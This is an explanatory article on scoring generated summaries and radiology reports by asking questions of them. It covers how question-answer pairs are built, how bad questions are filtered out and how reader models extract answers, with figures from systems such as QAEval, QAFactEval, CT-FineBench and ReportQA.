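# Scoring the factual consistency of generated text by question answering

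## What does it mean to score a text by asking it questions?

Question-answering evaluation is a family of automatic methods for measuring how much of one text's factual content is preserved in another. A program turns a text that the evaluator takes as correct into a list of questions with known answers. A language model then tries to answer the questions using only the text under evaluation, and the score depends on how many answers are right. Researchers developed the method between 2019 and 2022, mostly on automatic summaries of news articles. Since 2025, newer versions built on large language models have spread to medicine, especially to radiology reports that software drafts from X-rays and CT scans.

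The method involves up to three texts. The *reference* is the text that the evaluator takes as correct. The *candidate* is the generated text being evaluated. The *source* is whatever the generating system worked from, such as an article, a conversation or a scan. For a radiology report, the source is the scan and the reference is normally a radiologist's report on it. For a summary, the reference can be either a human-written summary or the source article itself. Papers often call evaluation against the article "reference-free" because it needs no human-written summary, but the article then serves as the reference.

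### Good sentences, wrong facts

Software that writes text can produce a well-formed sentence that is false, and nothing in its wording reveals the error. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives an example from a news summariser. The article reported that the world's oldest person had died a few weeks after her 117th birthday, and gave her date of birth as March 5, 1898. According to the summary, every word of which occurs in the article, she died on March 5, 1898.

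Durmus and colleagues also measured the gap between fluency and accuracy. They showed crowd workers sentences from several summarisers and asked whether each sentence made sense and, if it did, whether its content agreed with the article. On XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, an average of 90% of annotators judged the best system's sentences "meaningful", but only 61% judged them "faithful". Those summarisers are now obsolete, but errors in generated text can do more harm today. Yuan, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *CT-FineBench*, a benchmark for software that writes CT reports, point out that one mistake about the location, shape or severity of a lesion can compromise a diagnosis.

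### What word overlap measures

The usual way to score generated text has been to compare its wording with that of a reference text. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, both count *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. BLEU is based on precision, the share of the generated text's n-grams that also occur in the reference. ROUGE originally used recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the generated text, but people often report it as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

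*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) uses the sentence "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and its negation, "I am not writing my paper in Vancouver", to show the weakness of counting shared words. If the first sentence is the reference and the negation is the candidate, all seven words of the reference appear among the candidate's eight, which gives an F1 of 0.93 for single words. Five of the reference's six word pairs also appear, which gives an F1 of 0.77 for pairs. A candidate with roughly the same meaning as the reference, "I am drafting an article in Vancouver", gets only 0.57 for single words and 0.33 for pairs. The negation scores much higher than the paraphrase because "not" has the same weight in the count as "in" or "my".

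Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, set out to fix the treatment of paraphrases. Their metric runs both texts through BERT, a language model that turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on the words around it. It then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. For a reference of *m* tokens with vectors *u* and a candidate of *n* tokens with vectors *v*, recall is

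$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{1 \le j \le n}\cos(u_i, v_j)$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. Precision is computed in the same way but starts from the candidate's words, and the final score is again usually the F1 of precision and recall. This helps the paraphrase, since "drafting" lies close to "writing" and "article" close to "paper", but it helps the denial just as much. Each word of the reference also appears in the candidate, where the neighbouring "not" changes its vector only somewhat, and "not" itself is only one of the eight terms in the average.

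Yuan and colleagues ran the same comparison on whole radiology reports. They had a language model rewrite reference reports on chest CT scans in two ways, either paraphrasing them without changing any clinical facts or changing details such as a location or a size while keeping nearly all the wording.

| Metric | Paraphrased, facts kept | Wording kept, facts altered |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 28.0 | 70.0 |
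| ROUGE-L | 34.3 | 75.3 |
| BERTScore | 89.5 | 95.0 |

All three metrics give the wrong reports higher scores than the right ones. The BERTScore gap matters more than its size suggests because BERTScore values cluster near the top of the scale. A weak report generator in the same experiment, with a BLEU-2 of 4.1, still had a BERTScore of 80.6. The test is hard on these metrics by design. Real report generators rarely reproduce a radiologist's wording almost verbatim with a few details wrong, so the table overstates how often overlap metrics mislead in practice. It does show that these metrics favor similar wording over correct facts when the two conflict. The question-based score that Yuan and colleagues propose is higher for the right reports, at 74.5 against 39.1 for the wrong ones.

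*Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth, 2021) gives a more general explanation. Metrics that match tokens, whether by spelling or by vectors, match many tokens that do not express the same information, so they measure whether two texts are about the same topic. That does not help compare two reports on the same patient's chest, which are always about the same topic.

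### From shared words to shared answers

Scoring a text by asking it questions rests on the intuition that a reader should be able to answer the same questions from two texts that contain the same information (Raha, Christophe and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Examination Framework*). The approach also has a practical justification in medicine: Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *ReportQA* that clinicians routinely work from the radiology report without looking at the images, so a report is useful to the extent that it lets them answer their clinical questions correctly.

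Deutsch and colleagues describe an ideal version in which the question-answer pairs cover all the information in the reference, and the candidate yields an answer only if it contains the information needed. Real systems approximate the right quantity, but imperfectly, because their question sets have gaps and the models that answer the questions make mistakes.

Looking at answers can also separate kinds of error that an overlap score lumps together. An *omission* is a fact in the reference that is missing from the candidate. A *contradiction* is a statement in the candidate that conflicts with the reference. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of consistency metrics across eleven datasets, cites a news summary that gave a political activist's age at death as 87 where the article had 92. An *unsupported addition* is a statement in the candidate that the reference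 neither contains nor implies. In one summary from the study by Durmus and colleagues, a basketball player died in a helicopter crash, but the article described his condition as unknown. Many papers call unsupported additions "hallucination", but some also use that word for contradictions.

All three definitions are relative to the reference. In *TRUE*, Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues count a text as consistent if its factual content agrees with that of the text it should be based on, whether or not that content is true. If the radiologist who wrote the reference missed a fracture, a candidate that correctly reports the fracture contains an unsupported addition.

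### One small example

In an invented example, the reference is "12 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe with irregular margin. Small left pleural effusion." The candidate is "10 mm nodule in the right upper lobe with smooth margin. Mild cardiomegaly." A nodule is a small rounded spot in the lung, and an irregular edge makes it more suspicious for cancer than a smooth one. A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, and cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart. Nine of the candidate's thirteen words also occur in the reference. The other four, "10", "smooth", "mild" and "cardiomegaly", contain all of the candidate's errors and additions.

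The evaluation has four stages. The first turns the reference into pairs of a question and its *gold answer*, the right answer according to the reference. The seven pairs below follow the pattern of CT-FineBench, with a question on whether each finding exists and further questions on its attributes. None of them covers the size of the effusion, so a candidate that described a massive left effusion would pass all the effusion questions.

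Next, a question-answering model, the *reader*, receives the candidate and the questions, but not the reference or the gold answers. Its response to a question is the *extracted answer*. Often the candidate doesn't contain an answer, and the reader needs a way to report that. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, call this ability crucial because a summary may not contain the answer to any particular question. The output that explicitly reports a missing answer is the *null answer*. Yuan and colleagues write it as [NULL], Raha and colleagues have their model reply "IDK" (for "I don't know"), and Shi and colleagues add "Insufficient information" to a list of multiple-choice options. A question's *answerability* for a text is whether the text contains an answer to it.

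| Question | Gold answer (reference) | Extracted answer (candidate) |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a lung nodule? | Yes | Yes |
| Where is the nodule? | Right upper lobe | Right upper lobe |
| What is the size of the nodule? | 12 mm | 10 mm |
| What is the density of the nodule? | Solid | [NULL] |
| What is the margin of the nodule like? | Irregular | Smooth |
| Is there a pleural effusion? | Yes | [NULL] |
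| On which side is the effusion? | Left | [NULL] |

In the third stage, *answer comparison*, a rule or another model judges each extracted answer against the gold answer. Presence and location match, and "smooth" contradicts "irregular". Whether a size of 10 mm matches 12 mm depends on how much tolerance the metric's designer allows. The last stage, aggregation, combines the seven judgments into a score, which depends partly on how much credit a near miss gets.

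The three null answers come from two omissions. The candidate lacks the word "solid", which accounts for one null answer, and the whole sentence on the effusion, which accounts for the other two. If the candidate had contained the words "no pleural effusion", the reader would have returned "no" instead of a null answer, and the error would have been a contradiction instead of an omission. A doctor might well conclude from either version that there is no effusion, but only the version with those words makes a false statement.

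The enlarged heart is the candidate's most conspicuous invention, but it is missing from the table and has no effect on the score. The reference does not mention the heart, so none of the seven questions is about it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in CT-FineBench, which detects omissions well but does not penalize fabrications unrelated to the findings in the reference. The remedy is to draw questions from the candidate too and look for their answers in the reference, where "Is the heart enlarged?" would have no answer.

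*Reference-derived questions* test how much of the reference the candidate kept, and *candidate-derived questions* test whether the candidate's content has support. Scialom and colleagues call the first recall and the second precision, by analogy with n-gram counts. *Clinically Grounded Agent-based Report Evaluation* (Dua, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reverses the two terms.

### The systems

People answered the questions before machines did, and *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization* (Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad, 2019) traces the manual test back to work from 1998. The paper's system, APES, blanks out names in a reference summary and counts how many a machine reader can restore from the candidate summary. In 2020, FEQA, by Durmus and colleagues, and QAGS, by Wang and colleagues, instead drew the questions from the generated summary and checked the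 answers against the article. QAEval, by Deutsch and colleagues, returned to questions drawn from the reference and extended them from names to noun phrases, while QuestEval combined both directions. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to dialogue systems that draw on a given text. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which appeared at a conference in 2022, compared alternatives for each component of the pipeline and kept the best combination. Among the language-model versions, ICARE, by Dua and colleagues, gives two agents one report each and has them quiz each other with multiple-choice questions. The Cross-Examination Framework, which began in 2024 as a test of clinical summaries, draws yes-or-no questions from each text, answers them from the other, and keeps separate scores for omissions, contradictions and additions. CT-FineBench asks about the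 attributes of each finding in a CT report. ReportQA asks an average of nearly a hundred multiple-choice questions per report and covers chest X-rays and CT scans of the brain, chest and abdomen.

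## How is a reference text turned into question-answer pairs?

Before an evaluation, a program has to break the reference into separate facts and attach a question to each. A fact without a question, such as the size of the pleural effusion in the example above, has no effect on the score. Developers have made the pairs in three ways. Some systems pick phrases out of the text and write a question for each. Others start from a schema, a fixed list of things worth asking about, and fill it in from each reference. The Cross-Examination Framework has a language model write questions whose correct answer is always yes.

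### Answers first, questions second

A program that works from free text normally selects a phrase from the reference as the gold answer, then writes a question that the phrase answers. This order means the right answer doesn't have to be worked out afterwards.

Eyal and colleagues used a simple version of this in APES. A named-entity recogniser, a program that finds names in text, marks the people, nationalities, organisations, places and facilities in the reference summary. APES then copies each sentence once for every name in it and replaces that name with a blank. One of their reference summaries begins "Arsenal beat Burnley 1-0 in the EPL" (the English Premier League). This sentence becomes three questions, which blank out Arsenal, Burnley and the EPL in turn, and the other two sentences yield three more. Codes such as "@entity7" stand in for the remaining names, so a model cannot fill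 the blank using background knowledge of football.

Only names can be answers, so no question is about the score of the match. A candidate in which Arsenal won 3-0 could still yield six correct answers out of six. The method also needs texts with many names. Summaries in CNN/Daily Mail, a large collection of news articles with bullet-point highlights, contain six names on average. Those in the dataset of the 2011 Text Analysis Conference (TAC), an evaluation campaign for summarisers, contain 0.87. Eyal and colleagues therefore tested APES on only one of the five TAC topics, investigations and trials, where the average is 3.35.

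QAEval, the metric from *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, widens the choice from names to noun phrases. There are two ways to cut a noun phrase out of a sentence. A *noun-phrase chunk* is a short phrase without the other phrases that depend on it. A *maximal noun phrase* includes them all: the program walks down the sentence's grammatical tree from the root until it reaches a noun, then takes the whole branch. The sentence "Several churches in Baghdad have been attacked" gives these pairs:

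| Answer phrase | Question | Who selects it |
|---|---|---|
| Several churches in Baghdad | What has been attacked? | Maximal noun phrases |
| Several churches | What has been attacked in Baghdad? | Noun-phrase chunks |
| Baghdad | Where have several churches been attacked? | Noun-phrase chunks, named entities |

QAEval uses chunks, so the target and the place of the attacks get separate questions here. To generate the questions, Deutsch and colleagues further trained BART, a language model that turns one text into another, on 55,000 human-written question-answer pairs. Given one sentence from the reference with the chosen phrase marked, the model generates a question that the phrase answers. Because the input is only one sentence, a later sentence in the reference such as "He was released on Tuesday" can produce a question about a "he" whom the reader can't identify.

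The generator doesn't produce questions about details inside the answer phrase. From "A Turkish novelist was arrested", it produces a question about who was arrested but none about the novelist's nationality. Whether a candidate text containing "a novelist" or "a Turkish poet" gets credit then depends entirely on how the metric compares answers. Using nouns as answers also rules out more abstract questions, such as Deutsch and colleagues' example "What types of conflict have there been?", which their generator cannot produce from the sentence about the churches.

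Details hidden inside a long answer are a serious problem for radiology reports, because modifiers carry so much of the content. In "12 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe with irregular margin", the maximal noun phrase is the entire finding, so a question such as "What did the scan show?" would combine size, density, location and margin in one gold answer.

### Filling in a schema

Radiologists describe a fairly limited set of findings with a limited set of attributes, so a designer can list both in advance and then look up the attributes' values in each reference.

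Yuan and colleagues derived the schema for CT-FineBench from about 25,700 chest CT reports and 25,300 abdominal CT reports. A language model, Qwen3-Max, split each report into short sentences with one finding each and turned the sentences into *triplets* of finding, attribute and value. For example, "Fibrotic lesions in both lower lungs" becomes (fibrotic lesion, location, both lower lungs). The researchers grouped the triplets by finding and attribute and discarded every group that occurred fewer than 50 times.

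Four annotators then edited the remaining groups, each working alone on a share of the data. They removed attributes without clinical relevance, split vague ones such as "feature" into specific ones, and merged synonyms such as "position" and "location". Finally, they wrote a comment for each attribute they kept, with an explanation and at least five examples. The annotators could consult Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 for medical knowledge, so some of the clinical judgement in the schema may come from language models. The finished schema has 94 attributes for 18 chest findings and 89 for 30 abdominal findings.

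To make the pairs, Qwen3-Max received a report, one finding that the report describes as present, and one attribute from the schema with its explanation and examples. The model had three steps to carry out:

1. Decide whether the report describes that attribute of the finding. If it does not, no pair results.
2. Extract the value, for example "left lung".
3. Write a question that has this value as its answer. The question must name the finding and the attribute, and it must not contain the answer or a synonym of it.

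Yuan and colleagues also added questions about whether each finding exists. The process produced 44,268 pairs from 6,646 test reports, an average of 15.4 per chest report and 4.0 per abdominal report.

For ReportQA, Shi and colleagues had radiologists design the schema as a set of *knowledge trees*. One tree arranges findings and diagnoses from general to specific. Another holds 15 attributes, including presence, location, size, margin, severity, chronicity (how long a problem has lasted) and the radiologist's stated certainty. A language model extracts the contents of each report in two passes. After the first pass, the trees are revised where nodes were missing or ambiguous. In the second pass, the model maps each extracted item onto a node of the revised trees, and items that match no node are discarded. The extraction prompt requires the model to quote the report verbatim as evidence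 for every item and to leave a field empty if the report doesn't mention it.

Fixed templates then turn each combination of finding and attribute into a multiple-choice question. A template always produces the same wording and cannot add new premises, but any extraction mistake carries over into the question or its gold answer.

The trees also make partial credit possible. Suppose the reference mentions diffuse brain atrophy, a shrinkage throughout the brain, and the candidate mentions only brain atrophy. With a single question about the diffuse form, this candidate would score no better than one that missed the atrophy altogether. ReportQA therefore adds questions about a finding's *ancestors*, the broader categories above it in the tree, so the candidate fails the specific question but passes the broader one. As a result, a finding deep in the tree can generate more questions than one near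 the top, and its weight in the score depends partly on how finely the radiologists divided that branch. ReportQA also includes questions about findings absent from the reference, to catch false additions.

A schema should produce a question about a nodule's margin whenever the reference describes it, whereas a generator that picks phrases out of free text may miss it. But a schema produces no questions about anything its designers left out. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that CT-FineBench covers only the findings labelled in the original datasets. If a broken rib is not among the 18 chest findings, the benchmark will contain no question about it, even when a reference describes one at length. The cut-off of 50 also excludes rare attributes, which can be important in medicine.

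A question can also be ambiguous when a patient has two nodules. One published CT-FineBench question is "What is the diameter of the lung nodule in millimeters?", with the gold answer 12 mm. If the reference describes a 12 mm nodule on the right and a 5 mm nodule on the left, a candidate that reports both correctly gives the reader two answers, one of which will count as wrong. Another published question, about the margin of "the consolidation in the right lung" (a patch of lung filled with something other than air), avoids this by specifying the side. But if the candidate places the consolidation on the left, the reader may find nothing that fits the question, and the candidate then loses credit for the margin as well as the location.

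### Questions with only one right answer

In the Cross-Examination Framework, Raha and colleagues give a language model the whole text and ask for a set number of closed questions, usually ten, whose answer, according to the text, must be "yes". This requires no schema and no selection of answer phrases. The reader later replies "yes", "no" or "IDK", so comparing answers only means checking for a "yes". A question can cover a relation or an event as easily as a noun.

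An experiment supports using only questions whose answer is "yes". Raha and colleagues generated questions from news texts under two prompts, one that allowed only yes-questions and one that requested equal numbers of "yes", "no" and "IDK". They then checked whether answering each question from its source text gave the original label. Of 6,141 questions from the yes-only prompt, 99.4% kept their label. The mixed prompt did much worse on the 1,021 questions meant to be unanswerable. Only 22.3% were answered "IDK", while 357 were answered "yes" and 436 "no", so the model tended to write answerable questions when asked for unanswerable ones. The test shows that the labels are repeatable, which is somewhat weaker than showing that they are correct, since a model can make the same mistake about a sentence twice.

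Yes-questions contain the fact they are testing, a weakness that CT-FineBench's prompt expressly guards against. An example from Raha and colleagues suggests how much this can matter. A small model translated an English article about bats in Scotland into French and turned the bats into mice. Given the translation, the reader still answered "yes" to nine of the ten questions from the English article, including one on whether special recorders would track bat activity, and never answered "no". The word "bat" was already in the question, and the reader apparently treated a passage about mice as confirmation. An open question such as "Which animals will the recorders track?" would have produced "mice" as the extracted answer. The mistake showed up only in the ten questions derived from the translation, three of which the English article confirmed.

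A closed question can also combine more than one fact. Another question in the same set asks whether brown long-eared and Daubenton's bats are both part of the research. A candidate that mentions only one of the species must either pass or fail the whole question.

### How much of the reference the questions cover

Deutsch and colleagues measured coverage directly by comparing question sets with the results of the Pyramid Method. In that method, annotators divide several human-written summaries of the same material into short statements called *content units*, weight the units by importance, and score a candidate summary by the units it conveys.

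The study used 20 reference summaries from the 2008 TAC dataset. One of the researchers wrote a question by hand for every answer phrase that each selection strategy picked, 801 questions in all, and then matched each question to the content unit it was about, if there was one.

| Answers drawn from | Questions per summary | Content units covered | Questions that match a content unit |
|---|---|---|---|
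| Named entities | 11.7 | 57% | 83% |
| Maximal noun phrases | 17.3 | 77% | 82% |
| Noun-phrase chunks | 28.8 | 91% | 79% |

Noun-phrase chunks do much better than the alternatives, mainly because they yield more questions. About a fifth of those questions match no content unit, but they can still test real facts. For example, the annotators reduced the sentence about the Baghdad churches to "several churches have been attacked", so a question about the city tests a fact that the content units leave out.

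The 91% is probably an upper estimate of what an automatic system achieves. A person wrote the questions, and a content unit counted as covered if one question asked about it, even if some of its details went untested. For example, the content units include the Turkish novelist's nationality, but no question tests it. One person also did all the writing and matching, on a single kind of text.

For the radiology systems, the number of questions is a poor substitute for measuring coverage, because a hundred questions can concern the same ten findings and miss an eleventh. Shi and colleagues nevertheless cite the high number of questions per report that remain after filtering as evidence that coverage has not suffered.

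### Does the wording of a question matter?

Deutsch and colleagues compared BART's questions with hand-written ones for the same answers to see what is lost when a model writes the questions. BART's questions were wordier. They often copied most of the original sentence, including parts irrelevant to the answer, and some sounded unnatural. But nearly all were understandable, and the researchers found none that contained its own answer.

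Deutsch and colleagues then scored summaries from 58 systems with each set of questions and compared the scores with human ratings. The two sets of questions agreed with the ratings about equally well on single summaries. The model's questions did better at ranking whole systems, with a rank correlation at least 0.05 higher once the comparison included about six sets of articles. They found no clear reason for this in the data, but their best guess is that the copied words give the reader more to match against the summary.

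Fabbri and colleagues reached a similar result with QAFactEval. After finding the best combination of components for the pipeline, they replaced one component at a time and kept the others fixed. They tested on SummaC, a collection of six datasets in which people have judged whether summaries are consistent with their articles. The metric gives each summary a score, and a threshold determines whether that score counts as consistent. They chose the threshold on a random 80% of each dataset's validation portion and tested it on the other 20%. Results are reported as *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so random guessing scores about 50%.

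| Change to the best combination | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.5 |
| Answers from maximal noun phrases | 75.7 |
| Answers from named entities only | 66.4 |
| Generator: MixQG-base | 75.1 |
| Generator: MixQG-large | 74.9 |
| Generator: BART-large trained on other questions | 74.3 |
| Generator: T5-base | 67.0 |
| No filter for unanswerable questions | 73.8 |

The best combination uses noun-phrase chunks as answers and the same BART generator as QAEval. Restricting the answers to names lowers the score by eleven points, most likely because there are only about three names per summary. The choice of generator matters almost as much. T5-base, the weakest, produced questions in which about 47% of the words were new, and it sometimes invented content. The best generator's questions had only about 20% new words and were much longer, at 17 tokens against about 10 for the other models.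 The large version of MixQG did no better than the small one, so size does not explain the ranking. The two BART models differ only in the questions they were trained on, and this made a difference of three points. The test set was a fifth of the validation data, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

In one of their examples, a clumsy question worked better than a natural one. A summary reported that the football pundit Paul Merson was unhappy about Andros Townsend's selection for England. MixQG-large generated the question "What is Paul Merson not happy with?" The reader output "he shouldn't have been in the squad", a fair answer that scored only 0.30 against the gold answer. BART generated "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?", and the reader output "Townsend's call-up", which received a full score.

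QAFactEval draws its questions from the candidate and looks for the answers in the article, so applying these numbers to reference-derived questions is an inference. The inference seems safe for the choice of answers, because QAEval's coverage study, which draws questions from the reference and looks for the answers in the candidate, ranks the three strategies in the same order. It is less certain for the advantage of copied wording. Deutsch and colleagues did find that advantage with reference-derived questions, but they used readers from 2020 that relied heavily on matching words. CT-FineBench, which uses a much stronger reader, instructs its question writer to use general terms and avoid quoting the report. Copying also brings extra facts into the question, and if the candidate has one of them wrong, the reader may fail to recognise the passage that contains the answer.

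Research on question writing for its own sake treats copying as a fault. *ErrEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists needless copying from the passage among ten kinds of error in model-written questions. For a metric, the more damaging errors on the list are questions that are vague, contradict the passage, ask for information the passage lacks, or do not fit their intended answer. A mismatch between question and answer is especially harmful because a candidate can answer the question correctly and still lose the point.

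How often current models make such mistakes depends on the task and the strictness of the standard. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) describes university teachers who typically had to generate at least 15 multiple-choice questions to get five good ones. The rejected questions included some that hinted at the answer, some with two defensible answers, and one with no correct option. The rejection rate of two in three does not apply to factual scoring, because the teachers also rejected questions that were trivial or too easy, and a trivial question about a report can be useful. Ambiguous questions and missing answers would be just as harmful in either setting.

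### Throwing out bad questions

The simplest safeguard is to check that each question can be answered from the text used to generate it. If it can't, the question is faulty, and failing to find an answer in the other text tells us nothing about that text's content. QAFactEval generates questions from the summary, uses a question-answering model to judge whether the summary answers each one, and drops those that fail. Without this filter, balanced accuracy fell from 77.5 to 73.8. Questions generated from a reference can be checked against the reference in the same way.

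ReportQA filters questions in two stages, using the language model Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. The judge first tries to answer every question without seeing any report, and ReportQA removes the questions the judge gets right. The wording of such a question may give away the answer, or the answer may be true of nearly all patients, so a correct answer reveals little about the candidate. The judge then answers the remaining questions with the reference report, and ReportQA removes those it still answers with low accuracy. This second stage requires correct answers, so it is stricter than QAFactEval's filter, which requires only that a question have an answer. About 660,000 questions on 6,857 reports remained after both stages.

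The first stage would be hard to combine with the Cross-Examination Framework, because a model could get every question right by always answering "yes" without reading the text. The filter could therefore remove every question. It probably also removes some sound questions from ReportQA when the judge happens to guess correctly.

Filtering also makes the question set depend on the judge. When Shi and colleagues repeated the filtering with models of different sizes from the same family, many more questions remained with the larger models. A small judge presumably discards sound questions because it cannot answer them from the reference. On the reference reports, the smallest judge, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored only around 0.7, while the 27-billion-parameter judge was close to perfect, partly because filtering had already removed the questions it tended to get wrong.

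Language models are also unreliable at judging questions in general. Fu and colleagues had Llama 3 8B rate questions that human raters had marked down. It gave the top score to 83.7% of those marked low for answerability and 93.5% of those marked low for the fit between question and answer. When a separate small model first supplied a list of likely errors, the two figures fell to 71.7% and 81.3%. Llama 3 8B is small and by now old, and GPT-4o did better in the same study, correctly classifying 84.9% of questions as answerable or unanswerable. But a filter with that accuracy would still misjudge about one question in seven. ReportQA avoids asking a model to rate questions by answering them and checking the results.

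None of these filters can detect a mistake in the reference. If a radiologist typed "left" for "right", the question about the side of the effusion is clear, the report answers it, and the answer agrees with the gold answer. The pair passes every filter, and a candidate with the correct side is marked wrong. Using several references reduces the effect of such a mistake. The 2008 and 2009 TAC datasets have four human summaries for each set of articles, and QAEval averages its score over them, so an error in one summary affects only a quarter of the result. A CT scan usually has only one report, so its errors can't be averaged out this way.

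### How many questions are enough?

The systems differ widely in the number of questions they draw from one reference text.

| System | What a question targets | Form | Questions per reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| APES | A name | Fill in the blank | About 4.4 (CNN/Daily Mail) |
| QAEval | A noun-phrase chunk | Open | About 29 |
| CT-FineBench | An attribute of a finding | Open | 15.4 (chest), 4.0 (abdomen) |
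| ReportQA | An attribute of a finding | Multiple choice | 64 to 109, depending on the dataset |
| Cross-Examination Framework | A statement | Yes or no | Usually 10 |

In the first four systems, the content of the reference and the rules for selecting answers determine the number of questions. In the Cross-Examination Framework, the user sets it, and Raha and colleagues tested how this choice affects the stability of the scores. They ran the whole evaluation ten times on English news texts and their Japanese translations, with 3, 5, 10 and 20 questions per text, and recorded how much the scores varied between runs. The figures below are for coverage, the percentage of source-derived questions for which the answer based on the translation is not "IDK".

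| Questions per text | Variance, human translations | Variance, translations by Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.65 | 55.48 |
| 5 | 25.97 | 69.30 |
| 10 | 9.94 | 20.73 |
| 20 | 8.32 | 20.25 |

The table in their paper labels these figures as variance, but the discussion also calls them standard deviations. If they are variances, the coverage score for human translations had a standard deviation of about 5.7 points with three questions and 3.2 points with ten. Using twenty made little further difference, and the pattern was similar in French and Spanish. Raha and colleagues chose ten because twenty would have doubled the cost. Scores for translations by Qwen3-1.7B, a small and error-prone model, were less stable throughout, probably because when a text gets some facts right and others wrong, its score depends more on which facts the questions cover.

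Scores can be stable between runs, however, even if the questions miss much of the text. A model that picked the same ten prominent facts every time would produce very stable scores but never test the rest. Ten questions may be enough for the gist of a news story, but the two-sentence nodule report in the small example already needed more than seven.

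## How does a model read the answers out of the candidate text?

The reader takes the candidate and a question, and returns an answer or indicates that the candidate contains none. An *extractive* reader copies a run of words from the candidate. A *generative* reader writes its own answer, which can be a phrase, the letter of a multiple-choice option or a single word such as "yes". Most metrics from 2019 to 2022 used extractive readers. Newer metrics prompt a large language model, which their developers often call the "judge".

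### Copying a span

The reader in QAEval is ELECTRA-Large, a relative of BERT. Deutsch and colleagues used a version trained on SQuAD 2.0, a large set of questions about Wikipedia articles, because no summarisation dataset came with questions and answers. In its usual form, a reader of this type processes the question and the candidate together and computes a vector $h_i$ for each token $i$ of the candidate. Training also produces two fixed vectors, $a$ for starts and $b$ for ends. The score of the span from token $i$ to token $j$ is

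$$\text{score}(i,j) = a\cdot h_i + b\cdot h_j, \qquad i \le j$$

The program calculates this score for every pair of start and end positions, usually up to a maximum span length, and returns the span with the highest score. For the question "Where is the nodule?" and the candidate in the small example, "right" should have a high start term and "lobe" a high end term, so the program should extract "right upper lobe".

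A reader that extracts spans can only return words from the candidate, and a person checking the score can see where each answer came from. But it can't give an answer that doesn't appear in the candidate as one continuous span. If a report mentions a nodule in the right lung and, two sentences later, another in the left, no single span answers "Where are the nodules?" without including everything in between. "Is there a pleural effusion?" has no natural span because the word "yes" rarely appears in a report.

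### Writing an answer

In CT-FineBench, Qwen3-Max receives the report, the question, an explanation of the attribute and some example values, and writes a short answer or "no answer". A model that writes its own answers can combine facts from several sentences, but it may add something that isn't in the report. Its wording also varies, which makes the answers harder to compare.

ReportQA restricts the reader to a list of options, so answers can be compared by checking which option it picked. But the options reveal the plausible answers, a guess is sometimes right, and the candidate's wording may not fit any option well. The Cross-Examination Framework accepts only "yes", "no" or "IDK". This separates contradictions from omissions without a further step, but a "no" doesn't record what the candidate has instead. For the candidate with the smooth nodule, the reader would answer "no" to "Is the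 margin irregular?", and the results would not include the word "smooth".

A language model can also be prompted to copy its answer from the candidate text. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025), which scores translated paragraphs by question answering, uses extractive answers to keep the answering model from producing plausible answers that the text doesn't support. Unlike a model that scores spans of the text, a prompted model may not copy exactly, but a program can search the candidate for the returned words and reject the answer if they are missing.

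### How often is the answer right?

Deutsch and colleagues tested how well a model trained on Wikipedia questions answers questions about summaries. One of the researchers answered about 2,900 generated questions on summaries from four systems in the TAC 2008 data and about 2,300 on summaries from 16 systems in CNN/DailyMail. For each question, the researcher decided whether the summary contained an answer and, if it did, marked the words. When the model and the researcher both found an answer, the model's was correct 84.3% of the time on TAC and 86.3% on CNN/DailyMail.

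These percentages are based on far fewer than 5,200 answers. Only 14.2% of the TAC questions (roughly 410) and 36.3% of the CNN/DailyMail questions (roughly 830) had an answer in the summary, and the percentages exclude any of these that the model wrongly treated as unanswerable. They also depend on one person's judgement of which answers were right, which was much more generous than automatic word matching.

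To measure how much the reader's mistakes hurt the metric, Deutsch and colleagues replaced the model's answers with a human's and compared the new scores with human ratings of individual summaries. On TAC, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.43 with automatic answer comparison and from 0.44 to 0.58 with manual comparison. On CNN/DailyMail, it fell slightly with both. The dataset was too small for any of these differences to be statistically significant. The human also decided which questions had an answer, and the model was much worse at this, so part of the gain on TAC probably comes from those decisions.

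QAFactEval separated the two tasks by always using the same model to decide which questions were answerable and changing only the reader that supplied the answers. Balanced accuracy ranged from 75.7 with UnifiedQA-base, a generative reader, to 77.5 with ELECTRA-Large. A smaller ELECTRA reached 77.0. On a test set of that size, these differences may be mostly chance, whereas the worst question generator lowered accuracy by more than ten points in the same experiment. The choice among reasonably good readers therefore hardly matters once answerability is decided separately.

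Evidence from current language models on radiology reports is similar. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, gave 13 models 614 questions about 104 reports and asked for the shortest verbatim span that answers each one. Physicians had written the questions from the clinical referral without seeing the report. When the report contained an answer and the model gave one, about 30% of answers matched the annotated span exactly, another 53% overlapped with it substantially, and only about 3% shared practically no words with it.

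Word overlap somewhat overstates the models' performance, because "left pleural effusion" shares two of its three words with "right pleural effusion". On the 280 questions that two annotators answered, Sinha and McDonald also compared the clinical findings and relations in the answers. The annotators scored 0.858 against each other on this measure, and the models averaged 0.625 against a single annotator. Some of that gap comes from wrong decisions about whether a question had an answer, but the models are still clearly below human level.

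### Does the reader have to be large?

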